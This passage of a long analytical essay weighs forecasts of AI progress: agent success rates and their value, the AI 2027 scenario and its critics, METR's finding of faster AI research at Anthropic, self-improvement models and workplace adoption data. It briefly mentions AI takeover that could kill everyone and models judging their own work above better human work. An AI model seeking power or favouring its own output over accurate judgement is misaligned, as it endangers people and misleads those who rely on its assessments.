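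If that explanation is right, time horizons could keep growing on checkable tasks while judgement improves more slowly. Two tasks are too few to show how slowly, but accounts from OpenAI's staff provide a little evidence that judgement is improving. Infobae reports that the researchers responsible for GPT-6 Astra's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

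### What an unreliable agent is worth

Success rates of 35% or 46% sound too low for an employer to bother with. Whether they are depends on the cost of finding out that the agent has failed. Let C be the cost of having a person do the task, p the agent's chance of success, and v the cost of running the agent, instructing it and checking its work. If a person does the task from scratch whenever the agent fails, the expected cost of trying the agent first is

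v + (1 − p) × C

This is less than C whenever

v < p × C

At OpenAI's October success rates, trying an agent on a three-hour task saves effort if instructing it, checking its work and paying for the computation add up to the equivalent of less than 83 minutes of a researcher's time. In March the limit was 41 minutes. For a six-hour task, the limit rose from 47 minutes in March to just over two hours in October. Naam's standard of 80% success makes sense for work that nobody will check, but when someone does check the work, agents can be worth using at much lower success rates.

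The behaviour of OpenAI's researchers fits this. The median researcher's use of agents reached $2,400 a day in October at OpenAI's list prices. A survey also asked researchers what they would trade to keep the best agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These questions were hypothetical, and the researchers don't pay for the agents themselves. They also work at the company that makes the agents, on the sort of task the agents handle best. Still, they would be unlikely to answer this way if they considered the agents a nuisance.

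Delegating work to AI becomes less worthwhile when mistakes are hard to spot. TechRadar's account of the OpenAI report describes work that looks finished but needs substantial correction. If checking a three-hour analysis properly takes two hours, a 46% success rate is too low to justify delegating it. An employer could try to save time by having another AI system check the work, but Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

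AI agents tend to fail more often on work that takes longer to check. A person can quickly see whether a training run has crashed, and OpenAI's agents do best at monitoring. Judging whether a new evaluation measures anything worthwhile takes an expert's time, and METR's researchers spent that time on evaluations that models had designed but got none they could use.

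## AI 2027: from a trend to a changed world

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that runs from trends like METR's to a fully automated economy. In it, AI becomes superintelligent during 2027, meaning far better than the best people at essentially every intellectual task, and automates the whole economy within another year or two. Whether it then kills everyone depends on what governments do. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and their coauthors considered 2027 a plausible year for these events, though not their median estimate. They supported this view with five research appendices and a simulation. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

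### The steps and what supports them

The simulation estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the programming work of AI research 30 times as fast as a human researcher and at one-thirtieth of the cost. One of its two methods extends METR's 80% time horizon, which was about 15 minutes in early 2025. That starting point was measured, and the assumed doubling time of 4.5 months is partly based on data, since it lies between METR's long-run figure of about seven months and the 3.5 months METR had found for 2024–25.

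The forecasters had to judge how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need, and they disagreed. Nikola Jurkovic put it at 1.5 months of human work and Lifland at ten years. No experiment could have settled this in 2025, when no system came near either figure. The simulation then adds a few months for the system to become cheap, and subtracts time because AI would already be speeding up its own development. The authors preferred the other method, which starts from benchmark scores and adds estimates of how long it would take to close the gaps between the benchmark and the job. They also used their judgement to adjust the results for geopolitics and the economy.

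After the superhuman coder, the forecast depends on a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research. With a multiplier of 5, a company makes five months' progress in one month. Suppose that people without AI would need ten years to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. A constant multiplier of 5 would cut this to two years. But better AI should raise the multiplier, and if it doubled after every two years' worth of progress, all ten years' worth would take about nine months. These numbers are made up, but the scenario uses much the same reasoning to fit this step into 2027. In April 2025 nobody had measured a multiplier close to 5, and nobody knew how long people would need on their own, so this step rests almost entirely on judgement, as does the step from superintelligence to an automated economy.

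### Doublings that get shorter

The authors gave about 40% probability to ordinary exponential growth, in which the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. They gave about the same to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In that case the horizon goes from 15 to 30 minutes in 4.5 months, to one hour in another 4.1 months, and to two hours in another 3.6. The time needed for n doublings is

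4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. Starting from April 2025, the horizon would become infinite in January 2029. The ordinary exponential would have completed only ten doublings by then, just enough to reach Jurkovic's threshold.

The table gives the dates for both forecasters' thresholds, counting 167 working hours to the month and leaving out the simulation's other adjustments.

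| Growth from 15 minutes in April 2025 | 1.5 months of work | 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | January 2029 | May 2031 |
| Each doubling takes 5% less time | April 2028 | July 2029 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | September 2027 | May 2028 |

With Lifland's threshold, assuming 10% shortening instead of none moves the date by three years. Early data can barely distinguish the two curves. After one year, the ordinary exponential gives a horizon of 95 minutes and the 10% curve gives 115, a difference much smaller than METR's error bars. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 was four hours, ahead of both curves.

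With superexponential growth, the measured starting point hardly matters. If METR had been wrong by a factor of 60 billion, and the horizon in April 2025 had really been 15 nanoseconds, the 10% curve would reach 1.5 months only 15 months later than before, while the ordinary exponential would reach it 13 years later. When a Reddit user made this change in the AI 2027 simulation, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

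A computational physicist who blogs as titotal described this result in a June 2025 critique of the timelines model. titotal mainly objected that the 10% figure was among the most influential in the model, but the authors had barely justified it and had treated it as certain. They had argued that going from one-week to one-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-hour to one-week tasks. titotal doubted this, especially for AI systems that learn from existing text, because people have written far more tutorials for short tasks than for year-long projects. The authors also cited METR's faster recent trend. titotal replied that the faster growth could be a one-time gain from training systems to act as agents, and that many other curves also grow faster than an exponential.

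AI 2027 makes a better argument from the idea of an infinite horizon. An AI that could do everything people can, however long it took them, would have no finite time horizon, so the trend line has to bend upwards at some point if such an AI ever arrives. But this doesn't establish when the bend begins or how sharp it is.

The historical record doesn't settle the matter either. At METR's long-run rate, the ten doublings before April 2025 took about 68 months. The 10% curve run backwards gives 84 months, and the 4.5-month exponential gives 45. The 10% curve, which titotal criticised, is slightly closer, but neither fits well. Epoch AI later ran a fairer test by comparing how well curves predicted held-back data. But it attributed the acceleration it found to reasoning models, and a single improvement of that kind could mean a switch to a faster exponential rather than doublings that keep getting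 shorter.

### Revisions and the authors' own grades

Lifland checked titotal's essay for factual errors before it appeared. He disagreed about the method but accepted some of the criticisms, and agreed to withdraw the argument that progress should accelerate because companies now release models sooner after finishing them. titotal pointed out that shorter delays are a reason to expect less acceleration, because they make progress between releases look faster than it was. A revised simulation in June 2025 treated the 10% as uncertain.

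In December 2025 the group published a new simulation, the AI Futures Model. It focuses more on what limits research once programming is fast, mainly the computing power for experiments and researchers' "taste", or skill at choosing what to try.

Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with actual events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in an update they raised this to about 75% as of July 2026. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, including the prediction that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but be unreliable in practice.

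The individual results behind the average varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from AI 2027's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve originally published, which contained an error.

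If everything continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to slow, so they adjusted the 65% projection to mid-2028 to mid-2030. Their personal forecasts in early 2026 were later still. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's was the early 2030s, with superintelligence two years later.

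A score of 75% on the early steps is impressive for such a detailed forecast, and it is good evidence that the authors understood the indicators. It is much weaker evidence for the later steps, because someone who expected steady progress and no takeoff would have made similar predictions about revenue, computing power and test scores in 2025. Dividing the remaining time by 0.75 assumes that the later steps will follow the scenario, only more slowly, but they will not happen at all if the multiplier never rises far enough.

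Of the graded predictions, the one about how much AI speeds up research bears most directly on those steps, and in 2025 the speedup was behind schedule. The forecasters had lowered their estimate for early 2025, and by the end of the year they thought AI was speeding up research about as much as they had originally assumed it was at the start of the year.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The strongest evidence on this came in November 2026, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. From mid-August to late October, METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews with staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the findings at length. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the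 company's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration but warned that this figure was very uncertain, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. If that guess is right, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold by itself. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

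According to thezvi, a twofold speed-up by this date is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Benjamin Todd, a writer he quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and projects that Claude will lead research there by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative from the public version of a roughly 100-page report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say exactly how much. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown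 Calls* also mentions some disagreement within METR.

METR also listed reasons its estimate might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, adds that the jump may have happened only once, or that developers may have optimised for the measures.

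Staff estimates are much higher. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that Anthropic researchers put their productivity gain at twofold in February, using Claude Opus 4.6, and at fourfold with Claude Mythos Preview. By October, users of the best internal model put it at about twelvefold in informal polls. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Its own spring survey of AI users gives some reason for caution. METR's staff knew that people in earlier studies had overestimated such gains, and they reported smaller gains than any other group.

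Output figures have similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–25. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) calculates that, if each line is as good and as concise as before, researchers' output has more than doubled under every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree.

A twelvefold personal gain is compatible with a company that moves only twice as fast. Suppose half the time needed for an advance goes into researchers' own work and half into waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the researchers' work 12 times faster, the total speed-up is

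1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

and even infinitely fast researchers could not raise it above 2. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the general version of this problem. If thinking and experimental computing power are complements, so that each is of limited use without more of the other, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would soon run short of computers. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, in computing power or anything else. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it wasn't confident in this conclusion.

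### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A single doubling of research speed would bring dates forward but would not produce the takeoff in *AI 2027*. The takeoff requires better AI to speed up research enough that the next improvement comes sooner, even as improvements get harder to find.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu et al., 2026) models this as a set of feedback loops. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. Suppose AI that is 10% better makes research 4% faster, and this makes AI another 2% better. The elasticities are 0.4 and 0.5, and their product is 0.2. Each round of improvement is a fifth the size of the one before, so the total improvement levels off at 12.5%. If the product were above 1, each round would be larger than the last and progress would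 accelerate by itself.

They roughly calculate that the loops are below this point now but getting stronger. Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that self-improvement would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Karthik Tadepalli (2026) is less doubtful in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. His model holds computing power and human labour fixed, and AI progress becomes self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations. Self-sustaining progress requires AI to do more research tasks and to do them with less computation. He thinks the range of tasks is probably growing fast enough, but efficiency is so close to the threshold that uncertainty about it accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in his result.

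*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but point out that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the one before. This suggests that at least part of the speed-up comes from higher spending. If spending triples while progress doubles in speed, for example, each unit of progress costs 50% more. Garicano and Imas also estimate a model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

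This can be reconciled with METR's findings, because METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, and a research budget also pays for experiments, staff, and the computing power that runs AI agents. If Anthropic spends heavily on agents and they do useful research, AI and higher spending have both caused the acceleration. The two accounts differ more about the future. If every further gain costs more, progress can keep accelerating only as long as investors and customers provide rapidly growing amounts of money. Cheaper computation and more efficient agents could relax that limit, which is why Tadepalli's model depends so heavily on efficiency.

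The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith also quotes, expects a sharper change. He compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. In both fields, he argues, a system can check its results and practise thousands of times. He estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it works faster and never stops. The mathematical results make his argument hard to dismiss, but a proof takes little effort to check, whereas the only sure way to learn whether an idea improves a very large model may be to train one. Patel's factor of 50 applies to the researcher's work, so it is subject to the same limit as the twelvefold gain above.

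Even a self-sustaining loop might produce only narrow gains. Wu and colleagues distinguish improvement at AI-research benchmarks from improvement at the wider range of tasks that people pay for, and a system could improve rapidly on the benchmarks without getting much better at those other tasks.

### From better AI to a different society

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence transforms the whole economy within a year or two of arriving. Even economists who expect very large effects from AI find this speed implausible. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano says a revolution as big as the Industrial Revolution is very likely. But, like Ben Jones, he expects bottlenecks to hold back growth, since even a cancer drug invented by AI has to go through years of clinical trials.

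Körding and Marinescu make a similar argument about physical work in *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*. A baseball player with an infinitely capable brain would still miss balls that are out of reach or too fast for the body. They argue that intelligence and physical activity are complements in most of the economy, so extra intelligence helps less and less when the physical part stays the same.

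If developing a drug takes three years of thinking and seven of trials, AI that did the thinking instantly would make development only about 1.4 times as fast. But AI could also make the trials more productive. If one candidate in ten now succeeds and better predictions raised that to one in two, the same hospitals and patients would yield five times as many drugs. AI might also design robots for the physical work, and governments might relax their rules once the benefits were obvious. Nobody knows how much of the seven years is unavoidable.

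This reply is persuasive about the eventual size of the change, but less so about its speed. A seven-year drug trial that began in 2028 would end in 2035 no matter how well an AI had chosen the drug. Building the factories and power stations needed to make millions of robots would also take time, at least until robots could do the construction.

Smith gives a historical reason to expect some faster changes. Technologies often have little effect until they are good enough to be worth adopting, and then they raise productivity very quickly where people adopt them. He cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines. But these bursts were local, and an entire economy would change within two years only if they happened nearly everywhere at once.

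For comparison, Fortune (2026) describes an essay in which Imas and fellow economist Ben Moll examine the prediction that the world will be ten times richer in 15 years, which requires growth of 16.6% a year. Moll thinks this would happen only if several conditions were met at once, including automation spreading far faster than it ever has and enough demand for all the new output. *AI 2027* requires more than this in much less time.

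These bottlenecks would do little to prevent the scenario's worst ending, which, like the one Yudkowsky expects, could happen without AI first transforming the economy. Hanson grants that an AI far ahead of others in the military and security uses of coding could destabilise the balance of power, but he thinks the danger would be much smaller if many firms offered similar systems.

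## Counting users, firms and revenue

*AI 2027* is about systems that nobody has built yet. Other people argue from how widely existing AI is used. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said a month later that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. A year earlier, ChatGPT had just over 800 million weekly users and Gemini had 650 million monthly users.

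Weekly and monthly counts are hard to compare because someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user every month but as a weekly user in only about one week in four. Many people use both products, so adding the totals would count them twice.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) follows the results from September 2023, when 3.7% of businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the figure was about 10%. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, so a company that used AI only for its accounts could now count as an adopter, and the figure jumped to about 18%.

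Other surveys give much higher figures. Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, a speech by a governor of the US Federal Reserve, cites both the Census figure for large firms and a far higher one from the consultancy McKinsey. TechInformed describes a Federal Reserve staff note that compares three surveys, and Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, questioned nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Their estimates all date from late 2025 or early 2026:

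| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---|
| US firms that used AI to produce goods or services in the last two weeks | about 10% |
| US firms that used AI in any business function in the last two weeks | about 18% |
| The same, for firms with more than 250 employees | about 30% |
| US workers who use generative AI for work | about 41% |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia that use AI, according to executives | 69% |
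| US labour force employed at firms that have adopted AI | 78% |
| Mostly large firms that have used AI in at least one function (McKinsey) | 88% |

Some of the spread comes from counting firms in one survey and people in another. If one firm with 910 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each don't, then 10% of the firms use AI, but 91% of the employees work at a firm that does.

This can't explain the gap between 30% and 88%, because both are shares of mostly large firms. The Federal Reserve note suggests other reasons, including the wording of the survey question, how much use a respondent thinks is worth reporting, and what the respondent knows. An administrator who fills in a government form may not know what the marketing department does with AI. An executive answering a consultancy's questions may want the firm to look modern. Barr adds that some workers use AI without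 telling their managers.

Measured adoption also depends on which firms are surveyed. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) reports that 86% of the 2,473 small businesses Goldman Sachs surveyed used AI. In the Census data for October, the rate for firms with fewer than 50 employees was between 21% and 24%. Goldman had surveyed graduates of its own business training programme, who are not typical of small business owners.

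Even a single survey can mislead people about the trend. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a chart that the asset manager Apollo made from the Census data in September 2025. It showed that adoption at large firms had slipped from about 14% to 12%, and Apollo described adoption in the title as "trending down". On the broader question, adoption at firms of that size then rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

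That October the Bureau changed the wording again, because an executive order had told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering "do not know" then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, though nobody has shown that the new name was the cause. The share answering "yes" fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, but among firms that gave a definite answer it rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. Whether adoption went up or down that month therefore depends on whether the firms that didn't know are counted.

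### How much people use it

Workers' answers vary less. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from 28.2% in late 2024. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% used AI for work at least once a month. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* describes Census data in which about 55% said they used it on the job.

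Generative AI has spread quickly by historical standards. Barr cites a finding by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming that it spread through American workplaces as fast as computers did after the IBM PC arrived. But employers had to spend thousands of dollars on each early PC, whereas anyone with a browser could try ChatGPT for free. A new AI user therefore represents a much smaller commitment than a new PC user did in the 1980s.

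Frequent use is less common than access. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. American workers used AI in 6.3% of their working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in late 2024. If the 39.2% of workers who had used it that week accounted for all those hours, they used it for about 16% of their working time, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week.

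Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". According to a St. Louis Fed summary of the same title (2026), at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40% of occupations. The share of individual tasks for which at least half of workers use AI is under 3%. People doing nearly the same job differ a great deal in whether they use AI.

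Time savings are even more concentrated. Lazer and colleagues found that the 9% of workers who save eight or more hours a week account for over half of all the hours saved. Cyprus Mail's *AI use at work doubles in two years, ECB survey finds* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the euro area. People who use AI to write or debug code save almost eight hours a week, but only about 8% of workers use it for that. The same average could therefore result from small changes to every job or large changes to a few.

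Reorganising work around AI is harder than using it frequently. In *The AI Moment?*, Daly (2026), who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, gives the example of lenders that use AI to review loan documents and check finished applications. This saves time and money, but each application still goes through the same process. Daly compares this to replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor without changing the factory floor. In Goldman's survey, only 15% of the businesses had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

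So far, most firms report little effect from AI. Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firms over three years, although they expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. According to 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), an October revision of the study covers nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries. By then 78% of firms used AI, but executives said it added only about 0.2% a year to productivity.

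Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of businesses in the Census survey, answering around the start of 2026, saw no effect from AI on their total employment in the previous six months. Most of those businesses didn't use AI. If the other 4.3% all did, about a quarter of AI users saw an effect. But two years earlier, 5.4% of businesses reported an effect when only about 5% said they used AI, so either the adoption question missed some users or some of the reported effects weren't real.

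Weak results now don't rule out larger gains later. Barr cites evidence from manufacturing that productivity follows a J-shape, falling while a firm adjusts to a new technology and rising afterwards. This is a good reason to be patient, but supporters could use it to excuse any disappointing figure unless they say when the gains should appear.

### What people pay

Revenue is better evidence than a user count because customers have paid for the product. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in its securities filing, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year at the end of November. A figure of $70 billion had circulated in September, but Axios reported that this figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. A change in accounting can therefore add 40% to reported revenue.

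On either method, the two companies' combined revenue is roughly 0.1% of world output. It is growing very fast, but extrapolating that growth soon leads to absurd results. Anthropic's $17 billion a quarter is $68 billion a year, and three more years of twelvefold annual growth would bring it to about $117 trillion, close to the output of the world economy. The growth has already slowed. Revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, a rate that would multiply it less than fivefold over a year.

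Revenue can understate or overstate AI's economic effect. Users may value help they get for free, and a firm that pays $100 for software may save $10,000. But customers pay for experiments that fail. The Los Angeles Times article *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months without shipping a usable feature. That spending counts as revenue for Uber's suppliers even if Uber gained nothing from it.

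### What the saved hours add up to

A simple calculation turns survey answers into an estimate of the immediate productivity gain. Let a be the share of working hours in which people use AI, and s the time they save for each of those hours. Then

gain ≈ a × s

Bick and colleagues' survey gives 6.3% for a. For time savings, Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, asked AI users how many more hours they would have needed to finish the same work without it. The answers add up to 2.2% of all working hours, which means that s is about 0.35, or 21 minutes saved for each hour of use:

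0.063 × 0.35 ≈ 0.022

So output per hour could be about 2.2% higher than it would be without AI, if workers spent all the time they saved producing more at the same rate. They probably don't. Even if they did, they would have no more machines or buildings to work with. Giving labour a weight of 0.7 in production to account for this, as in the growth model discussed earlier, reduces the gain to about 1.5%. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) made a similar reduction in an earlier estimate. It found that users saved 5.4% of their hours and put the productivity gain for the whole workforce at 1.1%.

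Economists at the European Central Bank got a larger figure for time saved in the euro area. The median user saves three hours a week, about 7.7% of working time, and 48.8% of workers both use AI and save time with it. Multiplying the two percentages gives 3.8% of all working hours. The total reported savings could be higher because a few people save far more than the median. The economists warned against reading the figure as a productivity gain, since employers may have no use for the extra capacity.

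All of these estimates depend on people's memory of how long work used to take. Poleg points out in *Using Generative AI, and Saving Time With It* that people may overlook small savings, or credit AI with time they would have saved anyway. They may also forget the time they spend on AI's mistakes. Workers in a survey described by the Los Angeles Times reported saving about 11 hours a week but spending more than six checking output, fixing errors and rerunning prompts. If the 11 hours don't already account for this, the net saving is under five. Some of the extra work also falls on other people. The survey's report describes a junior engineer who submitted thousands of lines of AI-written code, which a senior colleague then had to untangle. Glean, an AI company, sponsors the institute that ran the survey, though this result does little to promote its product.

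The 2.2% is also a difference in level, not an annual growth rate. Reported savings rose from 1.6% of hours in late 2024 to 2.2% 18 months later, which added about 0.4 percentage points a year to potential growth. That is close to the 0.35 points a year that other European Central Bank research estimates for the euro area.

If AI assisted every working hour and saved the same 21 minutes each time, output per hour would rise by 35%. Spread over ten years, that is growth of about 3% a year, which would be remarkable for a rich country but is only a tenth of the rate that Davidson calls explosive. Wider use of current AI is therefore not enough for a transformation on that scale.

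A transformation would have to come from effects the calculation leaves out. It compares the time needed for the same work, so it misses products that nobody could make before and research that leads to more of them. It also misses most of what a firm could gain by reorganising. For example, a lender that redesigned its whole loan process around AI might need far fewer steps, which a survey about time saved on existing steps wouldn't capture.

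Work that agents do alone may be the largest omission. If a company's agents test its software overnight, this doesn't add to the hours employees spend using AI, so a doesn't change. And if an hour spent instructing agents produced 40 hours' worth of useful work, s would be 39 instead of 0.35. At that rate, even the present 6.3% of hours would more than triple output. Few workers are close to this gain, but a forecaster who expects capable agents has no reason to treat the present value of s as a limit.

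### "The Agentic Economy"

In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) treat several of these indicators as signs of a new economic order. They define an agentic economy as one in which AI agents, robots and automated protocols help choose, carry out and check economic actions. They distinguish this from ordinary use of AI, since a firm can use AI tools without handing over any significant decision.

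Their evidence is published statistics on AI investment, adoption by firms, industrial robots, electricity use in data centres, and projected changes in jobs. Corporate AI investment, for example, reached $252.3 billion in 2024. They calculate growth rates and measures of concentration for these series, and separate observed figures from projections. They conclude that the preconditions of an agentic economy are visible and that the "transition pressure" is strong enough to justify a new economic vocabulary.

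They also say that they aren't claiming the new order is complete, estimating any causal effect of AI on GDP, employment or productivity, or directly measuring how much firms delegate to agents. They explain that worldwide data on delegated tasks, errors and human overrides don't yet exist.

The missing measurement of delegation matters most, because delegation distinguishes an agentic economy from one with a lot of software. Their introduction nevertheless presents the claim that "the bearer of economic action is changing" as an observation. The indicators would look much the same if people only consulted AI and still made their own decisions. They are also not independent, since a single investment boom would raise spending, adoption and electricity demand together. Webster's objection to inferring a new society from larger quantities applies here almost unchanged.

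In one scenario from Barr's speech, AI stops improving and its effect on productivity fades, but nearly everyone still uses it, as they use email and search engines. Adoption could be just as high in a future where AI replaces whole professions, so economists can't use a high adoption rate to predict which is coming. More useful evidence would be the share of purchases, payments or hiring decisions that AI agents complete without a person's approval, and how often people reverse them.

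### Why diffusion might be slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI will spread through the economy much more slowly than researchers improve it. New methods have little economic effect until developers turn them into products and people learn to use those products well. Organisations then have to change their procedures, and they have good reason to go slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The label "normal" is somewhat misleading, since it includes electricity and the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

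The surveys give their argument some support. Reported savings rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of working hours between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, an increase of less than 40%. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, time horizons grew about 18-fold over the same 18 months. As Lewis showed, ability doesn't grow in proportion to time horizons, but if capability were the main limit on useful work, the savings should probably have grown faster. Anthropic's revenue grew at roughly the same pace as time horizons, which suggests that a minority of heavy users responded quickly to better systems while most workers didn't.

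In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restate the position for STABL, a new research organisation. They call advanced AI transformative, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects on society. They reject both the view that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and the view that technology must fit institutions as they are. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they want to know whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing and how regulators might change their procedures.

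They also doubt that success on checkable tasks will carry over to open-ended ones. In their own evaluation, agents wrote AI research papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. This agrees with METR's and Epoch AI's results on judgement. They plan to repeat the test, though, and the next generation of systems could do better.

Their position is compatible with a transformation as large as electricity's, but much harder to reconcile with one that takes only a few years. It makes the date depend on how fast institutions change, which nobody can infer from a chart of compute or test scores. Because they treat bottlenecks as things people can remove, they also cannot claim that the delay has a fixed length.

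Critics such as oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, reply that AI may be very different from earlier technologies. One difference, Sarma and colleagues noted, is that software can be delivered almost at once. But generative AI spread through workplaces at about the same speed as the PC, which suggests that delivery was not the main obstacle.

A stronger reply is that AI can do part of the adapting, whereas electric motors could not help redesign the factories that used them. Old software is a common reason organisations can't adopt new tools, and Barr reports that the Federal Reserve uses AI to translate old code and move systems to the cloud. In one project to update hundreds of databases, AI helped cut the time by half and caught 30% more problems during testing than earlier migrations. AI could also write training material, document a firm's procedures and propose better ones.

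How much this speeds things up depends on what causes the delay. AI can rewrite a bank's software, but the bank's managers still have to decide who is responsible when an automated loan decision is wrong, and regulators have to accept the answer. New firms can avoid some of this delay because they have no old procedures to defend, and Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use at younger firms. If such firms grow quickly and take customers from established ones, the economy could change faster than most existing organisations do. A new bank still needs a licence, though, so change through new firms will probably be quickest in lightly regulated industries such as software and advertising.

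## Expert panels and economic scenarios

People who expect equally capable AI can still disagree about its economic effects. To separate forecasts of capability from forecasts of those effects, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) described three levels of AI capability for 2030 and asked people how likely each one was. It then asked what growth and employment would look like at each level.

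### The survey and its three scenarios

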